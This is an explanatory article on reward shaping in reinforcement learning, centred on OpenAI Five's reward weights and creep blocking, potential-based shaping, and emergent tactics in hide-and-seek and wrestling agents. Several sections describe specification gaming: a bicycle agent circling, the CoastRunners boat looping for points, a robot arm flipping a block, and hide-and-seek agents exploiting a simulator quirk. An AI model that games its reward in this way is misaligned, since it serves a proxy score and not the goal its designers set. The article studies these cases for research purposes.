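In 2019, Berner and colleagues published the reward weights for OpenAI Five, which played five against five. OpenAI has never published the reward weights for the earlier two-against-two model that learned to block. The published weights can show how a reward of this kind could favour blocking, but not how strongly the earlier model's reward favoured it.

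| Event | Reward in 2019 | Likely effect of a good block |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | More last hits |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | More time near dying creeps |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16, on top of the gold and experience | More last hits |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | More denies |
| Losing or regaining health | Up to 2 for a full health bar | Less damage |
| Dying | −1 | Fewer deaths |
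| Winning | 5 | A slightly better chance |

Berner and colleagues gave the last hit a negative weight because the gold and experience already brought so much reward, and they put the total for a last hit at about 0.4 after the deduction. The exact total depends on the creep. One that brought 35 gold and 57 experience would be worth 0.16, while one that brought 50 gold and 90 experience would be worth 0.32. The hero would receive the experience for being nearby, so a block that lets it stay close to the creeps could be valuable even if the hero's timing is too poor for many last hits.

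Damage lowers the reward more when a hero has less health. Under the 2019 formula, going from full health to half lowers the reward by 0.56, and losing the other half lowers it by another 1.44, in addition to the penalty for dying. A hero that avoids a few attacks by fighting uphill loses less reward.

Rewards also counted for more early in the game, when the first block takes place. Later in the game, heroes are powerful enough to kill many creeps at once, and training would have concentrated on those larger rewards without an adjustment. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. A last hit one minute into the game kept about 95% of its listed reward, while one at 45 minutes kept about 10%.

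Finally, they subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's own reward. Suppose that in a one-against-one game a block gives the hero an extra last hit worth 0.4 and makes the opponent miss one worth the same. The hero's own reward goes up by 0.4 and the amount subtracted goes down by 0.4, so the hero gains 0.8. If both sides had gained a last hit, the changes would have cancelled out. The opponent's death adds 1 to the hero's reward, because the opponent's penalty of −1 is subtracted. In a two-against-two game, one opponent's missed last hit lowers the enemy average by 0.2, so each hero on the other team gains 0.2.

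The subtraction makes a deny worth more than the 0.15 in the table, because a deny also lowers the opponent's reward. With the 2014 experience figures, a lone opponent loses 26 experience, or about 0.05 of reward, as well as any last hit it would have landed. OpenAI said in 2018 that the subtraction was meant to stop the two teams from finding situations where both could gain, but it also lets an agent earn reward by making the lane worse for its opponent, even when the agent collects no more gold itself.

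With two heroes in a lane, the one that blocks may not be the one that gets the gold. OpenAI dealt with teamwork through a setting called team spirit, written τ (tau), which mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one of two heroes blocks, which lets its partner gain a last hit worth 0.4. The team average rises by 0.2, so the blocker receives 0.06 if τ is 0.3 and 0.2 if τ is 1. OpenAI raised team spirit during training, so the reward for blocking for a partner would have grown.

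### A reward that comes a minute later

Suppose a block leads to one extra last hit, 60 seconds later. The share of its reward that counts at the time of the block is

share = 0.5^(delay ÷ half-life)

In its 2018 post, OpenAI compared its half-lives of 46 seconds and later five minutes with the longest in two earlier papers. One introduced Proximal Policy Optimization and the other described Rainbow, a system for playing Atari games.

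| Half-life | Share left after 60 seconds | What a last hit worth 0.4 adds at the time of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (the Proximal Policy Optimization paper) | Less than 1 part in 10³⁵ | Effectively nothing |
| 4.4 seconds (the Rainbow paper) | 0.008% | 0.00003 |
| 46 seconds | 40.5% | 0.16 |
| 5 minutes | 87.1% | 0.35 |

With the two shorter half-lives, almost any immediate loss from blocking would outweigh a last hit a minute later. With OpenAI's settings, the last hit still has some value, although 0.16 is small in a game with so many other rewards.

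The reward for winning comes much later. If the game lasts 45 minutes, the 5 points for winning are worth about 0.01 at the start with a five-minute half-life, and practically nothing with a half-life of 46 seconds. A block would also raise the chance of winning only slightly, so its expected benefit through winning would be smaller still. Under settings like these, nearly all of the learning signal would have to come from gold, experience and health. The two-against-two games may have been shorter, in which case winning would count for more.

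Berner and colleagues later gave distant rewards more weight. They measured discounting by its horizon, the time it takes a reward's weight to fall to about 37%, and raised it to 840 seconds by the end of the project, which is a half-life of nearly ten minutes. In a separate test, they continued training an already skilled agent with several different horizons. Longer horizons made it win more often, even at 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns. They concluded that training could connect actions with rewards several minutes later. But an agent that has yet to learn the basics may find this much harder.

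### How the credit gets back to the block

As with the key in the corridor game, the value function allows training to strengthen blocking before the gold arrives. After each step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the value function had estimated:

δ = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and V is the estimated value. If δ (delta) is positive, the step turned out better than estimated, so training raises the estimate for the current state and makes the action more likely.

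In this example, the last hit is worth 0.4 and arrives 60 seconds after the block. A reward's value halves with every 46 seconds of delay, so a 20-second delay leaves 74% of it. The figures below are the extra value compared with an ordinary fight in the middle of the lane. They start at zero because the agent has not yet learned that the position of the fight matters. For simplicity, each stage corrects one estimate completely, whereas real training adjusts all of them slightly at once.

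1. Some fights happen to take place near the hero's tower, and in these the hero gets an extra last hit. Training raises the estimated value of the hero's position 20 seconds before the last hit to 0.30.
2. In later games, creeps again meet near the tower, and 20 seconds later the hero is in the position that training now values at 0.30. The estimate for the moment the creeps meet goes up to 0.22, even if the hero then misses the last hit.
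3. Sometimes the hero's creeps are running late before the groups have met. This usually leads to a meeting near the tower, so the estimate for creeps that are running late goes up to 0.16.
4. The hero now steps in front of its creeps and slows them down. The game has moved from an ordinary state to one that training values 0.16 more highly, so δ is positive within moments, although r is still zero. Training makes blocking more likely.

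A real block consists of many small movements. Each movement that delays the creeps a little would bring a small part of the 0.16, so training can reward good movements separately from bad ones.

In OpenAI's system, learning to connect a block with the gold that came later depended almost entirely on the value function. The algorithm calculated an action's advantage by adding up the δs from the steps that followed, each multiplied by both 0.95 and γ for every step of delay. After 20 steps, or less than three seconds, only about a third of the weight is left. After 60 seconds, less than one ten-billionth is left, so the δ when the gold arrives has essentially no direct effect on the advantage calculated for the block.

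The computers running the games also sent their data in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. A segment that began with the block would end before the gold arrived. Berner and colleagues had a similar problem when training the network to predict the probability of winning. If a segment did not include the end of the game, they trained the network to match the prediction it made at the end of the segment. They trained value functions in much the same way, so information about a distant reward could move back through the game one segment at a time, over many games.

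There is some evidence that this worked over long periods. Berner and colleagues gave successive versions of a second agent the same recorded match and compared the chance of winning that each predicted at every point. An early version, still a weak player, could already predict to some extent which situations led to victory, and later versions were more accurate. These predictions were separate from the value function, but both used the same underlying network.

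The value function gives the agent feedback sooner, but the later reward is still discounted. With a 46-second half-life, the last hit is worth only 0.16 at the time of the block, however accurately the agent estimates it. The network must also be able to detect that the creeps are late. The 2019 system could in principle do this, because its inputs included the position and speed of up to 30 creeps on each side.

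Its estimates must also be accurate enough to detect such a small difference. When agents got worse after they started using Divine Rapier, Berner and colleagues suspected that the item made rewards too variable for the agents to learn a reliable value function. Larger swings in reward could easily hide a small benefit from blocking. Longer training gives more chances to average these swings out, which may be why the blocking appeared in the run that continued through a holiday, though OpenAI did not test that explanation.

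### Finding the first block

The value function cannot strengthen blocking until the hero has slowed its creeps at least a few times. Heroes wandered aimlessly in OpenAI Five's first games, and a wandering hero will sometimes get in its creeps' way. If even a brief delay moves the fight slightly towards the hero's tower and brings slightly more reward, training could gradually turn accidental bumps into a full block. This is an inference from the rules of the game, because OpenAI did not describe the stages by which the two-against-two model learned.

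OpenAI's methods for encouraging exploration could have made those accidents more common. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level, first for the one-against-one bot and then for OpenAI Five. An unusually fast hero could more easily get ahead of its creeps and stay there. OpenAI did not list the settings for the two-against-two model, but if that model trained with the same variations, they may have helped it discover blocking without any reward for blocking.

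The gradual path has a weak point, because a partial block can be worse than none. Each side lane is the safe lane for one team, whose tower is nearer the usual fighting, and the offlane for the other. Esports Tales' *Creep blocking the 7.07 offlane* explains that version 7.07 of the game made creeps in these lanes meet closer to the safe-lane team's tower, even without blocking. If only the safe-lane team blocked, the creeps met within range of its tower, which made last hits harder and eventually pushed the fight the other way. If only the offlane team blocked, the fight moved towards its own tower, which also suited it. The safe-lane team had the advantage if both teams blocked or if neither did.

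The safe-lane team therefore wants to make the same choice as its opponents, and the offlane team wants to make the opposite one, so neither has a choice that is always best. Self-play in such a lane might produce an agent that blocks in only some games, since the other side can exploit a fixed habit. It would not necessarily produce the consistent blocking that players had recommended for years.

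The middle lane is more even, and blocking can remain worthwhile there after both sides have learned it. A hero that stops blocking while its opponent continues will fight nearer the enemy's tower. OpenAI did not say which lane the two-against-two model played in, or which version of the game. OpenAI Five was playing version 7.13 by June 2018, and the side lanes may have changed again by then. The incentive to block could therefore have been steady and strong or rather weak.

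Agents can miss a worthwhile behaviour when no gradual path leads to it, as happened with Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team. Early in training, heroes that approached Roshan had no chance of killing it, so they learned to stay away. By the time they were strong enough, they no longer tried. Berner and colleagues solved this by randomizing Roshan's health between zero and its full value during training, so agents sometimes met a Roshan that was easy to kill and could discover that killing it was worthwhile.

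A lack of reward was not the main obstacle, since the 2019 reward gave every hero on a team 5 points, as much as for a win, when the team gained the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops. An agent can't learn from a large direct reward that it never collects, but it can learn from a small indirect one if clumsy attempts already bring some benefit. The Roshan case also shows that designers can guide an agent towards a behaviour by changing the game instead of the reward. A report that a model learned to block without a reward term for blocking would mean less if the designers had, for example, slowed the creeps down to make blocking easier. OpenAI wrote that the model learned "without any special guidance", which suggests that nobody did this.

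### Learning from the result alone

OpenAI's two experiments with a reward based only on winning or losing test a much longer chain of consequences. The agent could learn to go for gold, experience, last hits and denies only because they eventually made winning more likely.

The one-against-one agent of 2018 learned slowly, and OpenAI reported that it improved little for a while in the middle of training. It still reached a rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players. An agent probably could not play at that level without being reasonably good at last hits, so the experiment is fairly strong evidence that rewarding only wins can teach the skills that a shaped reward normally reinforces during the game.

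In 2019, Berner and colleagues reported an experiment that used the five-against-five game and much less training than OpenAI Five received. Their ordinary agents in this comparison had a discount horizon of 180 seconds, which would reduce a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. For the agent rewarded only for the result, they lengthened the horizon to an hour, so that such a win would keep nearly half its value, and left all other settings the same.

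The agent reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. On the 2019 scale, a gap that large means winning practically every game, though the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. The 155 can't be compared with the 70 from 2018, because OpenAI calculated the two ratings in different versions of the game and against different opponents.

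Together, the experiments make it more plausible that an agent could learn a tactic like blocking indirectly. If an agent can learn to fight and gather resources from the result of a whole game, it should be able to learn something about where to fight from gold that arrives a minute later. But neither report mentions creep blocking. The 2018 agent may not have had to learn it, because OpenAI had trained the block separately for the one-against-one bot in 2017 and did not say whether the experiment used that component. In the 2019 experiment, the agent seemed weakest at the start of the game, when the first and most important block takes place. With enough training, an agent might still learn to block from a reward for winning, but gold and experience, which arrive sooner, are the more likely explanation for the two-against-two model's blocking if its reward included them.

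## When do shaped rewards produce tactics the designers did not want?

Rewards for gold and experience could lead an agent to block creeps, which good players do anyway. Such rewards can also lead an agent to keep collecting the extra points and neglect the goal. Researchers published a clear case of this with a simulated bicycle 20 years before OpenAI Five.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

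Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

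The agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal, which it did for about half of each circle, and was not penalised for moving away during the other half. Every lap therefore earned more reward, while riding straight to the goal would have earned the reward for getting closer only once. The reward function had no term for riding in circles, but Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that it favoured this behaviour.

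### Shaping that a loop cannot exploit

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards for progress without creating such loops. The designer first gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ (phi). States nearer the goal might have higher potentials. The extra reward for each step is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

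where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. An agent that moves to a better state gains reward, and one that moves back loses it again. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move to the goal, with no discounting. It starts at the far left, and the designer wants to encourage it to move right. The designer could give a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, or could assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the positions and 9 to the goal. A detour here means one move right and one move back.

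| Route | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for moving right | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the plain bonus, each detour earns 3 points and loses 2 for its two moves, so the bicycle scores highest by never arriving. With potentials, moving back cancels the 3 points earned by moving forward, so each detour loses 2 points overall. The potential-based total is 9 points above the original total in every row, so the routes stay in the same order.

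Discounting makes the γ in the formula necessary. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 3, then back. The first step earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. The second earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which discounting reduces to −2.7, so the two cancel. If the designer left γ out and used only the change in potential, the steps would earn 3 and −3. After discounting, the agent would gain 0.3 from each round trip, so it would again have an incentive to loop.

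The proof works in the same way for a path of any length. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later state, so after T steps only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Jenner and colleagues give conditions under which this is enough. The first term shrinks to zero if the agent continues forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials stay within fixed limits. The second term depends only on where the agent starts, which its policy does not control. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

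### Conditions at the end of a game

Most games end, so the designer has to make sure that the potential of the final state doesn't favour one policy over another, usually by setting it to zero. Klassen adds the condition that, if rewards aren't discounted, every policy must eventually reach the end.

The corridor game with the key and the chest shows why this matters. With γ at 0.3, the coin on the lid is worth 1 and the chest only 0.9, so the best policy is to take the coin. A plain bonus of 2 for picking up the key would raise the value of the key route to 2.9 and reverse the choice, although there is no loop. Suppose the designer instead gives a potential of 2 to every state in which the player has the key, and zero to the end of the game. The three steps of the key route then earn shaping rewards of 0.6, −1.4 and −2, and their discounted sum is

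0.6 + 0.3 × (−1.4) + 0.09 × (−2) = 0

The chest is still worth 0.9, and the coin is still the better choice. But if the potential for having the key were 10 and the designer forgot to remove it at the end, the player would keep 0.027 × 10 = 0.27. The key route would then be worth 1.17, so the best policy would change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a reward without the potential-based form may change the best policy if designers know nothing else about the environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that this still holds when designers know that certain moves are impossible, provided that the agent could, in principle, have separate actions for reaching different next states. However, these results mean only that some environment exists in which the added reward does harm. A reward without this form may be harmless in a particular game, but its designers have to establish that by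 other means.

### A safe reward can still be a poor teacher

The theorem is about the best policy, which training in a game as large as Dota 2 never reaches. Two rewards with the same best policy can produce very different agents after a month of training. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though the best policy stays the same.

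Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps to explain this. Some algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that such an algorithm makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its initial estimates included the potentials. The shaping therefore amounts to an initial guess about which states are good. Experience can correct a wrong guess, whereas the agent on the bicycle kept receiving its bonus however much it learned.

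The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that every state would then have a value of zero under the shaped reward, which would make learning easy. But a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent, so designers approximate them. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid, and each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total penalty expected for the remaining moves. In another experiment, the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

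Preserving the best policy can also make learning harder. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must explore a long way before scoring. Researchers often add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but agents can exploit it. An agent may stay near anything that keeps changing unpredictably, and in Montezuma's Revenge agents seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

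Earlier researchers had proposed several ways to give such bonuses without changing the best policy. One method subtracts all the accumulated bonuses on the last step of the game, another takes each bonus back after a delay, and a third gradually reduces the bonuses to zero during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, none of these did better than the ordinary exploration bonus. Forbes and colleagues developed a method that adjusts a bonus only where it would change which action looks best according to the game's own reward, and it outperformed the ordinary bonus. The ideal version of their method uses the true values of states and actions, but a real agent has to rely on its own estimates, which may be poor early in training.

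Many modern systems also change their extra rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares 12 families of adaptive methods and points out that the classical guarantee applies to fixed potentials. How quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner remains an open question.

The claim in the Brown slides that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper is probably too strong. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts typically design shaped rewards by ad hoc trial and error. In robotics, many reward functions still reward the agent at every moment for being in a good state, such as moving at the right speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with the potential-based version, which rewards only improvement.

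### The boat and the block

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward, so it cannot help if that reward is wrong. A wrong original reward may have been the problem in the two best-known cases of specification gaming.

*Faulty reward functions*, a 2016 OpenAI post, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect this goal, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, and it scored on average 20% more than human players, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* (which mistakenly calls CoastRunners a plane-racing game).

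Krakovna and colleagues' article for DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping that was not potential-based. That fits if the real reward was for finishing the race and the points for targets were added to it. OpenAI's account suggests that the score was the only reward. In that case the theorem would not have helped, because the original reward was itself wrong, and adding a potential to the score would have left circling as well rewarded as before. OpenAI would first have had to write a reward for finishing. It could then have added a potential based on the distance left, which would have given the boat nothing for a lap that returned it to the same place.

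A shaped reward can also fail without a loop. The robot arm flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it because its reward measured only the height of the block's bottom face. Suppose both blocks are 5 centimetres high. Stacking the red block on the other raises its bottom face to 5 centimetres, but so does turning it upside down on the table, which is much easier.

A commenter on a forum copy of Krakovna and colleagues' article asked why the arm had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which in this example would raise the red block's bottom face to 10 centimetres. The commenter suggested that this may have been too hard compared with turning the block over. If so, the agent found an easy way to earn a fairly high score, though not the highest that its flawed reward allowed. This is often enough to stop an agent from learning the harder skill.

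### Side effects in Dota 2

OpenAI's reward for Dota 2 was far more complicated than the bicycle reward. Berner and colleagues say they modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, and they acknowledge that that method's guarantees do not apply to it.

Some terms come close to the potential-based form. A hero that recovers its health gets back only the reward it lost when it was hurt, so it can't gain reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healing. If the agent had been rewarded for healing but not penalized for damage, the reward would have had the same flaw as the bicycle reward. But a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after it spends or loses the gold, and nothing takes back the reward for a deny. OpenAI also changed the discount factor and team spirit during training, while Ng and colleagues' theorem compares policies under one fixed discount factor.

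The agents developed at least one tactic that OpenAI disliked. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight any opponent who came near. Berner and colleagues thought this earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. By their account, the agents could have earned more under the reward as written. They had settled on a tactic that was hard to improve gradually, since a single hero that left the group would probably have done worse at first. With the bicycle, by contrast, the reward as written did favour riding in circles.

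Whether a tactic such as staying together is the best policy or a mistake can depend on the discount factor. If rewards have a half-life of 46 seconds, gold that the team misses five minutes later counts for only about 1% of its value, but with a half-life of five minutes it counts for half. Berner and colleagues do not give the discount factor used when the team stayed together.

OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to one or more lanes at the start of a training game. A hero lost 0.15 reward for every second it spent in the wrong lane. In three seconds it lost more than the 0.4 it could earn from a last hit, and in a minute it lost 9, more than the 5 it could earn for winning. OpenAI explained in 2018 that the penalty lasted until a randomly chosen time in the game.

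The lane assignments directly rewarded heroes for standing where the designers wanted them, because the designers thought the agents would not learn this from the consequences. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the assignments, found little benefit, and concluded that they might not have been necessary. They did not report whether heroes trained without the assignments crowded into one lane, so it is unclear whether the crowding disappeared by itself or mattered less than OpenAI had thought.

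OpenAI also accidentally gave its agents a heavy penalty for reaching level 25. In the online discussion thread *jsevillamol's Shortform*, jsevillamol saw the agents' good play despite this bug as evidence against the common view that training amplifies any small error in a reward. jsevillamol called the evidence "hardly conclusive", and someone replied that the many other shaped rewards could have helped the agents.

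It probably also mattered that the bug penalised reaching level 25, which heroes do only late in a long match. The four games that OpenAI Five played on June 6, 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. An agent could avoid the penalty by winning sooner. A bug that penalised last hits by the same amount would have been much harder to work around. OpenAI did not report how its agents responded to the penalty, so this case shows only that they could play well despite one serious error.

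An agent can also improve without earning more shaped reward. Berner and colleagues set to zero 128 learned parameters left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. The changed agent won about 55% of its games against the unchanged one, but its shaped reward was about the same. They believe that this is why training had not found the improvement. When they changed the parameters in other random directions, the agent always got worse.

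In this case, the agent missed wins because the shaped reward gave it no reason to make the change, not because it was exploiting the reward. Knox and colleagues warn that loopholes can be similarly subtle, limiting an agent's performance without dominating its behaviour, which makes them hard for designers to find by watching the agent. A few lost games in every hundred would be much harder to notice than a boat going in circles.

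### Exploit or solution?

Moving all five heroes together could be a bad habit or good play, depending on when the agents did it. In its 2018 post, OpenAI listed the "5-hero push", in which the whole team attacks together, among the high-level strategies that its agents learned with further training. Berner and colleagues report that the later agents relied heavily on large group battles when they were ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

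Krakovna and colleagues decide such cases by asking whether the agent achieved what its designers intended. This works well when everyone agrees on the intention. But designers seldom write down everything they intend, and they may not know what they want until they have seen the agent do something else. OpenAI described the goal of CoastRunners as most people understand it, but the reward did not include that goal.

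Knox and colleagues object to the usual vocabulary for a related reason. They argue that terms such as "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent for the reward designer's mistake, since the agent has correctly optimised a flawed reward. Their point about fault is reasonable, but designers still have to decide whether a tactic calls for a change to the reward.

The formal definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues does not address blame, because it compares only the proxy reward with the true reward. Their 2022 paper, also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, shows that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that select actions at random, a proxy is hackable except in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same way.

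Suppose a robot has an hour to clean a kitchen and a hallway. The true reward is one point for each minute of cleaning in either place, but the proxy counts only cleaning in the kitchen. A robot that spends 20 minutes in the kitchen and 40 in the hallway gets 20 on the proxy and 60 on the true reward. If it instead spends 30 minutes in the kitchen and then stops, its proxy reward rises to 30 and its true reward falls to 30. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though it rewards only useful work.

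Now suppose the robot has just three options: an hour in the kitchen, an hour in the hallway or an hour of rest. The kitchen gets 60 on both rewards, the hallway gets 0 on the proxy and 60 on the true reward, and rest gets 0 on both. Switching to an option with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward, so the same proxy is now unhackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist when the set of policies is finite.

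An agent's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If the agent can adjust those frequencies freely, it can nearly always find a small change that raises its return under the proxy reward but lowers its return under the intended one. If it can behave in only a few ways, there may be no such change. A proxy can therefore be safe for an agent with a limited range of behaviour and become unsafe when the agent learns to do more.

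In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with flawed proxy rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, for example by giving them larger networks, finer control over their actions or more training. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, agents switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour once they passed a certain level of capability. These results are better evidence than the level 25 bug, because the researchers chose the errors and measured both rewards. They also suggest that a flawed reward can look harmless until a more capable agent trains on it.

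The formal definition of reward hacking still requires someone to specify the true reward. This is unusually easy in Dota 2, because Berner and colleagues state that their goal was to maximise the probability of winning against professional players. A change in play that raised the shaped reward but lowered the win rate would count as reward hacking. Creep blocking would not count if it helped the agent win, but OpenAI never reported whether it did.

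Even winning may not cover everything the designers want. An agent that won every game by crashing its opponents' computers would have a perfect record, but OpenAI presumably would not have called that good play. Under the definition, this would be a failure only if the true reward already excluded it.

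## What have other agents discovered without being rewarded for it?

OpenAI published very little about the model that learned to block creeps. Other studies describe both the tactics their agents found and the reward they received, so they give a better idea of what agents can learn from an indirect reward. In most of them the agents competed against each other, and each side's progress changed what was worth learning for the other.

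### Hide-and-seek

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study, a team of hiders tried to stay out of sight of a team of seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could grab and move objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game began with a preparation phase in which the seekers could not move.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, hiders and seekers scored only after a preparation phase. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for leaving a square 18 metres wide. No term rewarded them for touching, moving or locking objects, but they went through six stages of play, most of which depended on doing so.

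| Stage | Tactic | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase the hiders, who run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers bring a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
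| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building their shelter | Later still |

The numbers are approximate. The figure for the fourth stage is about 110 million games, but elsewhere the researchers report that reaching it took 132.3 million games with their standard settings.

The fifth tactic, box surfing, relies on a quirk of the simulation. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, which they can do even when standing on a box, so a seeker that grabs the box beneath it and moves takes the box along. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment allowed some of these strategies. Box surfing is therefore good evidence of discovery, since designers can hardly have written a reward for something they did not know was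 possible.

### How one tactic creates the next problem

Suppose a game has 100 steps after the preparation phase. If the hiders only run away and the seekers see them half the time, both teams score 0. A shelter that keeps the hiders out of sight for 90 steps raises each hider's score to 90 − 10 = 80 and lowers each seeker's score to −80.

Before the hiders built shelters, a seeker that pushed a ramp around was wasting time it could have spent chasing. Now a ramp that gets it over the wall halfway through the game brings its score back from −80 to about 0, so learning to use the ramp is worth 80 points, although nobody has changed the reward function. Once seekers use ramps, the hiders can gain the same 80 points by locking the ramps away, which they had no reason to do before. The researchers call this sequence an autocurriculum, because the agents set each other increasingly hard problems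 that a designer would otherwise have to provide.

Hiders can build their shelter during the preparation phase, when every reward is zero, so the benefit comes only later, as with creep blocking. But even a single box between a hider and a seeker can keep the hider out of sight for a few steps, and each of those steps earns a point. This probably gave the hiders a gradual path from bumping into boxes to building with them, which the Dota 2 agents lacked with Roshan.

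The designers did influence the behaviour in other ways. They penalised agents for leaving the play area because, without a penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to run away with a box forever. They also gave the hiders time to prepare. Every agent was given actions for grabbing and locking, so the agents discovered uses for these actions but did not have to invent the actions themselves.

The agents' progress also depended on batch size, which is the amount of experience the system uses for each update. In OpenAI's experiments, agents trained with batches of 32,000 or more reached the fourth stage after similar numbers of games. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 had the same reward but never reached that stage in the games they were allowed. OpenAI also varied the layout and the numbers of agents and objects from game to game. When the researchers reduced this variation, fewer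 stages appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for a simpler tactic, such as running away with a box as a movable shield.

OpenAI compared the hide-and-seek agents with others that it rewarded for reaching unfamiliar arrangements of the objects. The others moved boxes around with no obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Competition seems to have led the agents to use the objects in ways that people would recognise. However, their skills, such as positioning boxes precisely, did not transfer well. On a set of new tasks, the hide-and-seek agents often did better than agents trained from scratch, but not by much.

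### Wrestlers and flag carriers

Some researchers reward basic skills directly and leave the tactics to competition. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, 2017) did this with simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies that wrestled, raced past each other and took penalty kicks. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018, published in *Science* in 2019) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena.

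| | Wrestling | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewarded throughout** | Winning | Game events such as picking up a flag, with weights that changed during training |
| **Rewarded only at first** | Standing up, staying near the centre of the ring | None |
| **Never rewarded directly** | Knocking the opponent with the head, stepping aside at the edge of the ring | Waiting in the enemy base, following a teammate |

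In the wrestling game, called Sumo, the winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw both lost 1,000. A randomly moving humanoid can barely stand, let alone push another over, so Bansal and colleagues began with a reward for movement and gradually replaced it:

reward = α × movement reward + (1 − α) × reward for the result

The result counts only on the last step. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0, usually within the first 10–15% of training. For the movement reward, humanoid wrestlers gained 5 points for each step with the body above a certain height and lost 5 for each step below it. They also lost points equal to their distance from the centre of the ring, plus small penalties for effort and impact.

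Standing was therefore directly rewarded at first. Once α reached 0, it was rewarded only indirectly, because a wrestler that fell over lost the match. The agents kept standing and also developed tactics that neither reward measured. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. In another game, one agent learned to raise an arm to stop a runner, and the runner learned to duck. The goalkeepers are a less clear case, because the researchers gave them 500 extra points for a save in which they touched the ball and another 500 for a save that left them standing. The researchers added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

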